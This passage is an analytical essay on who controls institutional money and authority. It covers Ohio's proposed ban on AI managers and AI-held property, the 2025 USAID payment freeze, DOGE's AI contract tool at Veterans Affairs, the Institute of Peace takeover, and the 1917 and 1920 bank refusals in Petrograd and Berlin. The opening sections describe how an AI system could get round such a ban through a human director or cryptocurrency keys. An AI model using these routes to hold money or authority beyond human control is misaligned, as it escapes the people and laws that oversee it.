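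The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced by Representative Claggett in the 2025–2026 session, goes much further. It would prohibit AI systems from serving as officers, directors, managers or in any similar role in a company or partnership, and would void any such appointment. It would also prevent AI systems from being recognised as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

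A court could well treat the software in Bayern's operating agreement as a manager, whatever the agreement calls it. The rule on property is easier to get around, because the bill counts any entity with legal personhood as a person. If a company without members operates the software, the company may itself be the person responsible, and it would then keep the money. A developer could also claim the money, and the bill does not rank the two claims. It is also uncertain how far Ohio could apply the ban to a company formed in Virginia. The company might have a valid manager in one state and none in another.

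### What a ban would stop

None of this would prevent a human director from signing what an AI system recommends. Ohio's bill provides for people acting on AI recommendations, since it makes owners and users responsible for the resulting harm. If the director reads, approves and signs a contract drafted by the AI, the supplier has a contract with the company and no reason to ask who wrote it. The director would have formal authority in law, but the software might have most of the real authority, as could happen with Albanian procurement officials.

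A ban would not stop an AI system from spending cryptocurrency either. In the Bitcoin network, many computers maintain a shared record of payments, and anyone who has the private key to some coins can spend them without giving a bank their name. Bayern pointed out in 2014 that software could pay people this way for physical work. For instance, it could hire someone to fill a vending machine, check that the machine was full and send the coins. Ohio could declare that the coins belonged to the software's developer, but the developer could not move them without the key, so a court would have to find and seize the computer that held it.

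Small jobs of this sort need little recognition, as RentAHuman's escrow payments show. Running a shop or a port for a year requires more. A landlord wants a tenant who can be sued for unpaid rent. An employer has to report wages and pay taxes under a name the tax office knows. American banks must verify their customers' identity. When an LLC applies for credit, according to Arbel and colleagues, the bank looks it up in the state registry and contacts its managing members to confirm who may act for it. A company without members has nobody who can confirm this. Its founder could open the account before leaving, but the bank might freeze it at the next review.

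Courts are the hardest to replace. Bayern thinks judges could let people sue software that has no company behind it and could enforce judgments by seizing its keys. That would help a vending-machine supplier who had not been paid, but software without personhood still could not sue a supplier who had taken its coins and disappeared. The software would have to pay in small instalments or hold the money in escrow, and accept some theft.

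An AI system that needs to sign leases, pay wages and use the courts would therefore use a company with a human director, and a strict ban would affect what happens if that director takes the company's money. Suppose the system pays a sole director $5,000 a month to sign what it drafts, and the company has $200,000 in the bank. The director could transfer the whole balance to herself and gain 40 months' pay at once. If the company had members, they could dismiss her and sue. Under Bayern's operating agreement, the software might have the legal power to do both. Ohio's bill would void that power, leaving the director who took the money as the only person entitled to complain on the company's behalf.

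The AI system could require two directors' signatures for large payments, as many firms do, but the two directors could collude. It could also keep most of its money in cryptocurrency and send the company only what it needed each week. That would limit the loss, but the company would then have too little in the bank to persuade a landlord to sign a ten-year lease.

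## How the United States halted aid work in 2025 by stopping payments

Whoever controls an institution's bank account can also refuse to pay. In early 2025 the US government used that power to stop most of its foreign aid within weeks. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran health, food and development programmes in about 130 countries, mostly through contractors and charities that hired local staff. Officials in Washington closed clinics remotely by telling the organisations running them to stop work and withholding the money that paid the nurses.

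### From the president's order to the clinic

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for the suspension of foreign aid funding, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Global Health Council v. Trump*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio imposed a pause four days later, and officials sent stop-work orders to aid organisations. A standard clause in federal contracts lets the government use such orders to halt work for up to 90 days and requires the contractor to keep its costs down in the meantime. A contractor that kept working risked having to cover the cost itself.

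The freeze also stopped payment for work already done. Contractors usually invoice after doing the work, while charities with grants withdraw federal money as they spend it. SCOTUSblog's *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* puts the disputed bill for work done before 13 February at nearly $2 billion.

Rubio exempted life-saving humanitarian aid on 28 January, but the exemption was of little use to many organisations because they still received no money and could not buy fuel or pay staff.

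The administration also cut off employees' access to buildings and computers. On 1 February it put USAID's two most senior security officials on leave after they refused to let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, into restricted areas. Two days later it closed the headquarters, and many employees could no longer log in. Without a login, they could not approve invoices or release shipments, even if they opposed the policy.

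The payment stop soon affected food supplies and health services. On 10 February USAID's inspector general warned that food worth more than $489 million was at risk of spoilage or diversion in ports, in transit and in storage. In April the World Health Organization reported that 70 per cent of the 108 country offices it surveyed had seen health services disrupted, though other donors' cuts contributed. In July the State Department confirmed that it would destroy almost 500 tonnes of high-energy biscuits held in Dubai because they were about to expire. The government had already paid for the biscuits, and aid workers could have handed them out, but nobody with the authority to release them did so in time.

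On 10 March Rubio announced that the government would cancel 83 per cent of USAID's contracts and move the remaining 1,000 or so to the State Department. USAID stopped running programmes on 1 July.

### How quickly the government paid

An unpaid contractor could spend its reserves, send staff home or try to borrow against its invoices, though a bank would hesitate to lend against them when the government had stopped paying. It could also sue, as two groups of organisations did on 10 and 11 February. They included the large contractors Chemonics and DAI and the refugee charity HIAS.

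Within three days, on 13 February, Judge Amir Ali temporarily barred the government from pausing payments on contracts that existed before Trump took office. But he declined to stop officials from terminating individual contracts or making personnel decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State*.

On 18 February the government told Ali that it was complying with his order even though it had decided to cancel most foreign aid payments, because the order let it enforce the terms of its contracts. The organisations called this "sheer pretext", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Officials Failed to Restart USAID Funding, Judge Says*. Ali found that the government had not restarted the funding but did not hold it in contempt.

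On 25 February Ali gave the government until the end of the next day to comply. Chief Justice John Roberts paused that deadline. On 5 March the Supreme Court voted five to four against lifting Ali's order, and told him to consider how fast the government could feasibly pay. The ruling came 40 days after Rubio's pause began. A charity with $2 million in the bank at the start of the pause and a monthly payroll of $1.5 million would have run out of money that day.

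Ali then told the government to pay the plaintiffs for their earlier work by 6 p.m. on 10 March. The injunction he issued that day extended to organisations that had not sued and required about 300 payments a day, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. In April the government asked him to suspend the part covering those other organisations. The plaintiffs did not oppose this, and he granted a partial suspension the same day. The plaintiffs were still asking for enforcement in the summer, and on 21 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025), granted their motions in part.

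The government could blame some of the delay on a shortage of staff to pay thousands of invoices, but it had caused that shortage by putting most of USAID's employees on leave.

### The legal arguments about the money

The aid organisations argued that Congress decides how much the government spends and that a president who dislikes a programme must ask Congress to cancel it. They could cite *In re Aiken County*, an appeals court ruling. According to Midpage's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State*, that ruling bars the executive from refusing to spend appropriated money unless it follows Congress's procedures. The organisations also argued that, before ending funding, officials had to consider how far recipients had relied on it.

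The administration answered that the president directs foreign policy and that the contracts themselves allowed termination. It also argued that the organisations had gone to the wrong court or had no right to sue. Claims for money under a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to education grants. The Impoundment Control Act, which limits a president's power to withhold funds, gives the right to sue to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

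The administration's case for withholding payment was weakest for work already finished. The four dissenting Supreme Court justices objected to Ali's procedure and to his rejection of the government's immunity from suit. Neither objection amounts to a claim that the government did not owe the money.

The government did much better in court on future spending. On 13 August an appeals court held that the organisations could not sue over the withheld funds in the way they had tried, but two weeks later it left open a narrower legal claim. The organisations pursued that claim, and on 3 September Ali ordered the government to commit the expiring funds by 30 September, when the authority to spend them would lapse.

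Trump had asked Congress on 28 August to cancel about $4 billion of this money. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, and that period would last until at least 12 October. The administration could therefore let the spending deadline pass without winning a vote. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order by six votes to three, finding that the act probably barred the lawsuit and that the harm to foreign policy appeared to outweigh the harm to the organisations.

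That order was temporary and did not settle whether the withholding was lawful, but it allowed the deadline to pass. The organisations filed a new complaint in January 2026, partly about what should happen to the expired funds, and the government asked the court to dismiss it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing and gives no total for unpaid invoices.

### The contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs

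Software helped to choose which contracts to end at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. A February executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March and wrote a tool for the review the next day, partly with AI, according to ProPublica. He said that nobody could check 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. At an hour per contract, the review would have taken 375 people 30 eight-hour days. The VA employs more than 400,000 people, but few of them would have understood the contracts well enough to judge them.

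The tool told a language model to mark as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, any contract not "directly supporting patient care". It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. That is about 1,600 words, and the opening pages of a federal contract are often standard forms, so the model could easily label a contract without receiving the description of the work.

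The model also flagged a contract for internet service, which a hospital needs even though it isn't medical treatment. ProPublica attributed this to unclear and conflicting instructions. The tool sometimes greatly overstated a contract's value. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, according to *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files*, a webinar announcement from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Lavingia told ProPublica that he was sure mistakes had been made.

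VA employees made the final decisions. In the interview, which Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* republished, Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review" and that he had simply given employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top. It is less clear how much freedom they had to disagree. In cancellations before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal email limited the justifications to 255 characters. If reviewers of his list worked under similar rules, they could have let a contract end without the time and expertise needed to save it.

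The VA's press secretary defended DOGE's review as a "commonsense precedent", and the department said it was examining all of its 76,000 contracts, according to a ProPublica article republished by Truthout. Democratic members of the Senate committee on veterans' affairs later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had disclosed, ProPublica reported. Nobody has shown how many of these the VA would have kept without the tool. At least one contract that the tool flagged and the VA later ended was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that somebody at the VA presumably still wanted to use.

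As with Albania's plans for procurement, an official could have formal authority over each decision while software determined which files got attention. Cancelling a contract by mistake also takes less effort than buying something by mistake, because the supplier only has to stop work.

### The takeover of the US Institute of Peace

The administration met much more resistance when it tried to take over the US Institute of Peace, whose leaders disputed its right to do so. Congress founded the institute in 1984 as an "independent nonprofit corporation" for research and training in resolving conflicts. The president appoints 12 of its 15 voting board members, and the other three are the secretaries of state and defence and the head of the National Defense University. *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (Howell, 2025), a federal judge's ruling on the dispute, describes what happened.

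By law, the president could remove an appointed member for serious misconduct or incapacity, on the recommendation of eight voting members, or with the agreement of four congressional committees. On 14 March 2025 a White House official dismissed all the appointed members by email without using any of these routes. The three remaining members then appointed an official, Kenneth Jackson, to replace the institute's president, George Moose, which left the institute with two presidents.

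Staff refused to let DOGE representatives into the building that day, and refused again when they came back with FBI agents. Over the weekend, agents visited the home of a security manager who was on medical leave. Colin O'Brien, the chief security officer, said in a sworn statement that one of the agents told him he was under investigation. A senior federal prosecutor said he would open a criminal investigation into anyone who obstructed access to the computers.

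Moose and his lawyer feared that the government would pressure the institute's private security firm, Inter-Con, so they suspended its contract. On Monday, 17 March, four Inter-Con employees came to the building anyway, after DOGE officials threatened the firm with the loss of all its government contracts. The institute had deactivated their badges, but a fifth employee arrived with a physical key. The guards went to the room where the institute kept its firearms. O'Brien locked down the building, and he and Moose called the city police to report a trespass.

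The police let Jackson and the DOGE officials in behind them and escorted Moose, O'Brien and the institute's lawyer out. About 15 officers were outside by then, and O'Brien saw police fetch lock-picking tools from a vehicle to open another door. DOGE could not use the computers until two days later, when members of the institute's technical staff helped, including one who drove from Georgia.

After that, the new leaders met little resistance. By the end of March they had dismissed nearly all of the institute's 400 or so employees and arranged to transfer its headquarters to another federal agency for free. Only four or five employees remained in May.

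The police had accepted Jackson's claim immediately, although the law was far from clear. The institute's founding statute described it as independent, but two cabinet members sat on its board and it gave grants from public money. Howell herself refused the institute an emergency order on 19 March because she could not tell from the arguments she had heard whether the president had acted lawfully.

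### Later rulings on the institute

On 19 May Howell ruled for the former leaders. She held that Congress could limit the president's right to dismiss the institute's board, because the institute was part of the federal government but not of its executive branch, and used little or no executive power. Everything the new leaders had done was therefore void. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* quotes her calling the takeover a "gross usurpation of power". Moose and his colleagues returned to the building that week.

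They lost it again after 27 June, when three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the ruling in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025). The judges thought the government would probably win its appeal because the institute used substantial executive power. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025), the institute's grants and fellowships shaped foreign affairs through "soft power", and a president who could not control them could not fully pursue his own foreign policy. The America First Policy Institute welcomed the decision as a victory for government accountability in *U.S. Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025). The full appeals court declined to reconsider the decision in July.

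The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the justices ruled that a president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling helps the administration, but it doesn't settle whether the institute uses executive power.

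Some limits on dismissal have survived. On 10 November 2026, in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026), the same appeals court upheld a law requiring a separate board to approve the dismissal of the head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. The court found the requirement consistent with the president's constitutional powers. The institute's former leaders can cite the ruling, although its facts are different.

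The institute's former leaders have won one small victory. The administration put Trump's name on the headquarters in December 2025, and in September 2026 the former leaders asked the appeals court to stop it from carving the name into the building, according to Fayaz (2026), in *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building*. The court forbade the carving on 30 September. *The Court Blocked the Carving* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, explains that the court left the administration in control of the institute.

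### Why stopping work is easier than starting it

For an aid programme to deliver medicine, someone in Washington has to approve the invoice, a contractor has to pay its staff, a driver has to bring the medicine, and a nurse has to hand it out. Withholding payment eventually stops all of them, and it requires only the cooperation of those who run the payment system. The administration could replace officials who refused, as it did with USAID's security officers, because withholding payments is easy to learn.

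The administration could not take over the institute without the guard with the key, the police and the technician from Georgia, any of whom might have refused to help. Each had to treat Jackson as the rightful president or fear what would happen if they didn't. In terms of the five conditions, there was a rival claimant until the police chose between the two. After that, the new leaders could dismiss hundreds of people by email.

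The power to stop payments can also make people act, if they have enough to lose. Inter-Con's employees entered the building of an organization that had just suspended their contract, because the firm stood to lose its many federal contracts. The task was over within a day. The same threat would have had less force against Moose, whom the administration had already dismissed. Unpaid workers also don't always stop at once. Federal employees have often worked through weeks of government shutdown because they expected back pay.

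Judges had the same difficulty when they gave orders to the administration. The appeals court stopped a stonecarver with a one-page order, but Judge Ali needed officials to find, approve and pay thousands of invoices, and he was still dealing with motions to enforce his injunction more than four months after he issued it.

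## Officials who withheld money from armed rulers in Berlin and Petrograd

The Trump administration could halt aid payments because the people who ran the payment system treated its orders as the government's. An armed group that seizes a capital can't count on officials to do the same. In Petrograd (now St Petersburg) in 1917 and in Berlin in 1920, new rulers backed by soldiers asked the central bank for ten million in the local currency, and its officials refused. Wolfgang Kapp, who took over Berlin in March, did not get the money and gave up on the fifth day. The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd on 7 November and had five million roubles about three weeks later.

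### Kapp's takeover of Berlin

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. In early 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the disbandment of the Ehrhardt Brigade, a volunteer unit of about 5,000 men stationed near Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around the capital, refused to accept the order. On the night of 12 March he sent the brigade into the city to overthrow the elected government. His ally Kapp, who ran East Prussia's agricultural credit banks, was to be chancellor.

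Noske asked his generals to defend the government, and nearly all advised against it. *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966) gives General Hans von Seeckt's reason as "The German army does not shoot at the German army". President Friedrich Ebert and most of the ministers fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart, leaving behind a call for a general strike. By the morning of 13 March, nobody in Berlin was resisting Kapp by force.

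Arnold Brecht, a senior official, had stayed behind in the Chancellery. He remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolutionary government had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the office's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn to uphold the constitution, under which Gustav Bauer was chancellor. The man objected that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser, yet had worked for Ebert after the revolution. Brecht answered that the last imperial chancellor had told officials to work for Ebert, but neither Ebert nor Bauer had asked anyone to work for Kapp. He put on his coat and left with the stamps.

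Brecht held that an office passes to a new holder only if the old one hands it over or the constitution provides for it, so armed force could not transfer it. It also mattered that the soldiers let him leave, because a regime that wanted his cooperation badly enough could have arrested him and taken the stamps.

### The signature that the Reichsbank required

*Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, an excerpt from a book by a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, describes how officials refused Kapp money from the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. He asked for ten million marks, and the bank's officers replied that the request lacked an authorised signature. The undersecretaries, the senior civil servants in the ministries, had all refused to sign. When Kapp signed the request himself, the cashier rejected his signature as worthless.

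Kapp needed only one undersecretary to give in, but they all had the same reason to refuse. Ebert's government had proclaimed that Germans still owed obedience to it alone.

Refusing Kapp was easier for the cashier than for the undersecretaries, because he could cite the signature rule, while an undersecretary who refused to sign was taking a side on who should govern Germany.

The refusal is well documented. The historian Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, writes that the Reichsbank declined to pay the rebel soldiers' wages, and GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, also records that the bank refused the putschists money. The evidence for the sum and the scene with the cashier is weaker. Martin (1991), in *Social defence*, tells much the same story about cheques that no official would sign, but he and Sharp both drew on the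 historian D. J. Goodspeed. Martin also warns that writers who favour nonviolent action, Sharp among them, present such episodes differently from writers who emphasise state power or class struggle.

Kapp also could not find qualified people for the cabinet of experts he had promised, and some posts stayed empty. Officials in the government grain bureau threatened to strike unless he resigned. According to Sharp, Kapp's daughter arrived at the Chancellery on Saturday 13 March to draft the new regime's manifesto and found neither a typist nor a typewriter, so the text missed the Sunday papers.

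### Why the putsch failed

The general strike is the main rival explanation for Kapp's defeat. It began in Berlin on Sunday 14 March and spread across the country the next day, when 12 million people stopped work. Trains stopped running, and the capital had no electricity, gas or running water. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government and, when they declined, threatened to have strike leaders and pickets executed without trial.

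Historians have disagreed, partly along political lines, about who deserves credit for defeating Kapp. *Die Einheit der Arbeiterbewegung rettete die junge Republik*, a literature review by Czitrich-Stahl and Holze in a Marxist journal, traces the West German view to a 1967 book by Johannes Erger. In that view, officials defeated Kapp by refusing and delaying, and the strike alone would have been too weak. East German historians gave the main credit to the Communist Party. Czitrich-Stahl and Holze reply that the party had too few members for that, and in their title they credit the unity of the labour movement. The Communists also rejected the strike call at first and joined a day late, which weakens the case for crediting them.

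Brecht attributed the collapse equally to the shallowness of the whole venture, the workers' resistance and the loyalty of most top ministry officials. He was one of those loyal officials and had an interest in praising them, so his account is more believable for giving them no more credit than the other two causes. The historian Erich Eyck, whom Sharp quotes, also named both the strike and the higher civil servants.

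The strike and the officials' disobedience are difficult to separate as causes because many of the same people took part in both. The civil servants' federation joined the strike on 16 March, and a clerk who stayed at home that day was both a striker and a disobedient official. But some officials had refused before the strike began. Brecht left the Chancellery on Saturday morning, when the usual crowd was still hurrying to work near Potsdam Square.

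The army was divided, which gave the resistance time to work. General Märcker, the commander in Dresden, would not work with Kapp, but he would not back Ebert unconditionally. Many of his colleagues also waited to see who would win. In the Ruhr, according to research that Czitrich-Stahl and Holze summarise, the force of the strike and the workers' armed resistance kept a general who sympathised with the putsch from openly joining it. Towards the end, some military units and the security police turned against Kapp. After Kapp stepped down on 17 March, Lüttwitz tried to carry on for another day, but his commanders deserted him.

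The Reichsbank's refusal probably did little of this by itself. Four days are too few for missing wages to break up a military unit, and the Ehrhardt Brigade was still intact when it marched out of the government district on 18 March. It fired machine guns into a booing crowd, killing 12 people and badly wounding 30. The missing money made more difference to Kapp's prospects, because he could not credibly promise to pay soldiers or officials the next month.

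Many officials in the east of the country did go over to Kapp. Schneider reports that the state of Prussia later removed three provincial governors, three district governors and 88 county administrators because they had been ready to follow him. They had worked under the same constitution as Brecht, so loyalty to the legal government evidently depended on an official's politics and surroundings as well as on the law.

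### The refusals in Petrograd

The Bolsheviks met just as much resistance from officials when they took power. *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a report in the rival Socialist Revolutionaries' newspaper *Delo Naroda*, says that officials at the foreign ministry laughed when Leon Trotsky introduced himself as the new minister. He told them to go back to work, and they went home. By 10 November, three days after the seizure of power, employees in all the ministries had passed resolutions of protest. Food ministry staff recognised only the Provisional Government that the Bolsheviks had overthrown, and finance ministry staff decided to strike until the country had a national government.

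The leaders of the railway workers' union also refused to take Bolshevik orders. They discussed a strike but decided against one because it would interrupt the food supply. Petrograd's officials therefore resisted without a general strike like the one that helped officials in Berlin.

The State Bank regulated the circulation of money and acted as banker to all the other banks. Valerian Obolensky, whom the Bolsheviks put in charge of it, described the struggle a year later in a Soviet economic newspaper. His article, Obolenskii-Osinskii (1918), *How We Got Control of the State Bank*, is a victor's account, but he admits a good deal of confusion and fear on his own side.

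The new government demanded ten million roubles. The bank's manager, Ivan Shipov, and his staff answered that the rules did not let them use the bank's money for the needs of the state, and that the State Treasury had to order a transfer from its own account. The bank had enough cash. Shipov said on 17 November that it had paid out more than 600 million roubles in the previous week to the army, charities and representatives of what he considered Russia's legitimate government.

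On 20 November the finance commissar, Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, arrived with soldiers, sailors and a band to take the money by force. The 21 November entry in Project 1917, which republishes texts from that year day by day, reports that the "new government" had tried to take ten million the day before. The attempt failed because of the bank's guards and minor employees, who had supported the Bolsheviks until then but now feared looting. Menzhinsky withdrew the troops to avoid a strike by the whole staff.

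The Bolsheviks then tried to follow the rules. Some of the bank's senior officials advised them to issue a decree ordering the bank to transfer ten million roubles from the Treasury's account without waiting for the Treasury's order. Menzhinsky, Obolensky and two others brought the decree to the bank on 24 or 25 November. One of Shipov's assistants pleaded ill health and asked to resign, and another refused without giving a reason, although both had recommended the plan the day before. The heads of department read out a declaration that they still did not recognise the Soviet government.

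The bank's staff therefore had two grounds for refusing the Bolsheviks. The missing Treasury order mattered less than the staff's view that the Bolsheviks were not the rulers of Russia. The staff had been paying people they considered legitimate, and they raised this second objection when the Bolsheviks offered a way around the missing order.

### How the Bolsheviks got five million roubles

The Bolsheviks dismissed Shipov and both assistants, and the next morning all but four or five of the bank's officials were on strike. Accountants, messengers and caretakers came in, but the accountants could not carry on by themselves. Some of Obolensky's group knew banking from books, but none knew the State Bank's procedures or even how many vaults it had. The group asked workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards to lend them bookkeepers.

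The Bolsheviks were not choosy about qualifications. Pestkovskii (1922), in *New Director of the State Bank*, recalled going to their headquarters at the Smolny Institute that month to look for a job. When he mentioned to Menzhinsky that he had studied finance, among other subjects, at the University of London, Menzhinsky told him that in that case they would make him director of the State Bank.

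Lenin told Obolensky that until they had the keys to the vaults, seizing the bank was only talk. On the second day of the strike, sailors brought in the three men who held the keys and seals of the main cash office: the manager of the bank's Petrograd office, the head cashier and the head bookkeeper. The men refused to go back to work but handed over the keys when the Bolsheviks threatened to arrest them. The new managers opened the cash office on the third day and obtained the keys to the main vault in the same way. When someone emptied the keys onto a table in front of Lenin, he said he wanted money, not keys.

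With the keys and the sailors, the Bolsheviks could have taken the cash immediately. They waited another three days because they feared that an open robbery might send the accountants home too. Obolenskii-Osinskii explains that some of them had little sympathy for the new government and came to work out of professional duty, because they considered the bank a public necessity like the water supply.

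So the Bolsheviks staged a withdrawal, putting a government decree in the cash box in place of five million roubles. After much argument, they got the cashier to enter the payment in the ledger and the accountants to count the notes. The accountants began to murmur angrily, and Obolensky admits that he panicked and ran downstairs for the guards. Two dozen armed soldiers lined up along the table, packed the money into bags and dragged them to a car. To calm the accountants, the new managers let them elect two cashiers to go to Smolny and watch how the government spent the money.

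This happened around the end of November, less than a week after Shipov's dismissal. The sum was half of what the Bolsheviks had asked for and less than 1 per cent of what the bank had paid out in the week Shipov described. Taking it did not mean they could run the bank, which had to guard a vault but also keep accounts and move money between other banks. On 27 December (14 December in the calendar Russia then used) the government nationalised all the banks. It merged the private ones with the State Bank, whose management it had already replaced.

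### Why the outcomes differed

Petrograd's bankers withheld money from the Bolsheviks for about three weeks after they seized power, roughly five times as long as Kapp's regime lasted in Berlin. The Berlin officials only had to outlast a regime that strikers and wavering generals were already bringing down. If the Bolsheviks had fallen on their fifth day, the State Bank's refusal might now be as famous an example of successful resistance as the Reichsbank's.

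Sharp and Jenkins, in *The Anti-Coup*, argue that noncooperation can prevent people who hold government buildings from controlling the state. They also observe that people who stage coups normally want to keep the civil service intact and bring it under their command. Kapp likewise wanted to take over the existing state, and as the head of a credit institution he presumably understood why banks require an authorized signature. He did not use his soldiers to take the Reichsbank's money by force, although they were willing to shoot strikers.

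The Bolsheviks had less reason to let procedure stop them, because they meant to replace the old state anyway. Sympathetic organisations also supplied them with substitute staff, who were poor replacements for experienced bankers, but getting cash out of a vault requires much less skill than running a central bank. It also helped that soldiers and shopkeepers paid in banknotes could know what the notes were worth without recognising the new government.

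The Bolsheviks and Kapp's soldiers also applied force differently. At the State Bank, sailors fetched the people who held the keys and threatened them with arrest. This got results within days, whereas a parade of troops outside had achieved nothing. Kapp's soldiers asked Brecht a question and let him leave with the stamps. If they had taken each undersecretary aside and threatened to jail him unless he signed a document, one of them might have signed. The Reichsbank would then have had to decide whether a coerced signature was valid.

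Officials in Berlin also had another government to obey. Ebert's cabinet was meeting freely in Stuttgart and had told them not to serve Kapp. In Petrograd, the Bolsheviks had arrested most of the Provisional Government's ministers. Its leader, Alexander Kerensky, had escaped, but his attempt to retake the city with loyal troops failed within a week. Staff at the education ministry had promised to stay away until somebody formed a legal government. Strikers in that position don't know when their strike will end, and they lose wages while they wait.

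Officials who obey whoever holds legal title to office can refuse an armed usurper, but the same principle binds them to a ruler who comes to power legally. Brecht noted that the 1920 putsch targeted the constitutional president, whereas in the early 1930s the president himself appointed the new chancellors. Most ministry officials sided with the president both times. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933, and within days the new government dismissed Brecht from the civil service.

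## Recognised governments without an army in Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela

In Berlin and Petrograd, the officials who withheld money worked in the same city as the soldiers who wanted it. States also keep money abroad, where their soldiers cannot go, and foreign banks and courts generally follow their own governments' view of who may spend it. Alassane Ouattara in Côte d'Ivoire and Juan Guaidó in Venezuela both won foreign recognition of their authority over such money while a rival president kept the ministries and most of the armed forces. Ouattara's rival, Laurent Gbagbo, fell less than four months after losing his legal right to the state's accounts. Nicolás Maduro stayed in power for almost seven years after the United States recognised Guaidó.

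### Two presidents in Abidjan

Côte d'Ivoire, the world's largest cocoa producer, had been divided since a brief civil war in 2002. Gbagbo's government ran the south, and a rebel movement, the Forces nouvelles, ran the north. The 2010 presidential election was supposed to reunite the country. The electoral commission announced that Ouattara had won the second round, held on 28 November, with 54.1 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Council, led by an associate of Gbagbo, cancelled the results in seven northern departments and declared Gbagbo the winner.

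Ivorian leaders had agreed that a United Nations envoy would certify the election. According to the United Nations (2011), the envoy used more than 20,000 tally sheets to check the result and concluded that Ouattara would have won even if Gbagbo's complaints had been valid. West African governments and the African Union recognised Ouattara by 9 December.

Both men took the oath of office and formed a government. Ouattara's was based in the Golf Hotel in Abidjan, where UN peacekeepers protected it from Gbagbo's troops outside. The International Crisis Group's *A Critical Period for Ensuring Stability in Côte d’Ivoire* (2011) puts the government's army and police at 55,000 men and the Forces nouvelles, Ouattara's armed allies in the north, at about 10,000. Most senior officers in the regular forces had pledged allegiance to Gbagbo.

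### The fight over the central bank

Côte d'Ivoire shares a currency, the CFA franc, with seven other West African countries. The regional central bank, the BCEAO, issues it from Dakar in Senegal, so Gbagbo could not print money. On 23 December the currency union's ministers decided that only "officials regularly designated by the legitimate government" could use the state's accounts, according to a statement quoted by MyJoyOnline. They cited the international decisions to recognise Ouattara, so from then on only his representatives had the right to sign for withdrawals.

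Withdrawals continued for the next month despite the rule. The bank's governor was an ally of Gbagbo and kept him supplied with cash, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d’Ivoire*. elEconomista's *Ivory Coast strife draws in central bank* reported a claim by one of Ouattara's allies that Gbagbo's side had withdrawn 78 billion CFA francs, about $160 million, between 24 December and 12 January, and his suggestion that security forces were pressing staff at the Abidjan branch to pay out. Another member of Ouattara's camp gave a total of 57 billion francs in Fox News' *Gbagbo seizes Ivory Coast electricity company*. The bank would not comment on the accusations, and both figures come from people with a reason to complain. If the figures are roughly right, Gbagbo got more money in a month with the governor's help than the Bolsheviks got by using sailors against a bank that opposed them.

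The union's member states forced the governor to resign on 22 January 2011. Three days later his interim successor closed all the bank's branches in Côte d'Ivoire, and Gbagbo's forces broke into them. Gbagbo's finance minister announced on television that the government was seizing the offices and that employees would answer to local officials instead of Dakar, according to KUNC's *Ivory Coast leader tries to seize regional bank* (2011).

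The United Nations wrote that the troops had "reportedly" removed about $400 million, while Ouattara's side said the offices held little cash. The difference matters because $400 million was slightly more than the country's annual military budget. Neither account is reliable, since the UN did not say where its figure came from and Ouattara's side wanted the seizure to look futile.

Even a vault full of cash would have solved only part of Gbagbo's problem, because commercial banks rely on a central bank both for new banknotes and for settling what they owe each other. Soldiers could occupy the central bank's branches in Abidjan, but they could not make its headquarters in Dakar honour a transfer ordered from Abidjan.

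### Salaries and cocoa

In mid-February most of the country's private banks closed, saying they were short of cash and their staff were not safe. The closed banks held 80 per cent of the banking system's assets, according to the IMF's *Annulation de l'accord au titre de la facilité élargie de crédit* (2011). Gbagbo's government responded on 17 February with a decree taking over the local offices of BNP Paribas, Société Générale, Standard Chartered and Citibank. Fox News' *Ivory Coast's Gbagbo seizes 4 international banks* reported that these four held the accounts of virtually all civil servants, and that soldiers and police were posted outside the two French banks the day after the decree. According to Cocks and Aboa's *Ivory Coast's Gbagbo to reopen seized banks on Monday*, the government wanted the French branches working again within days.

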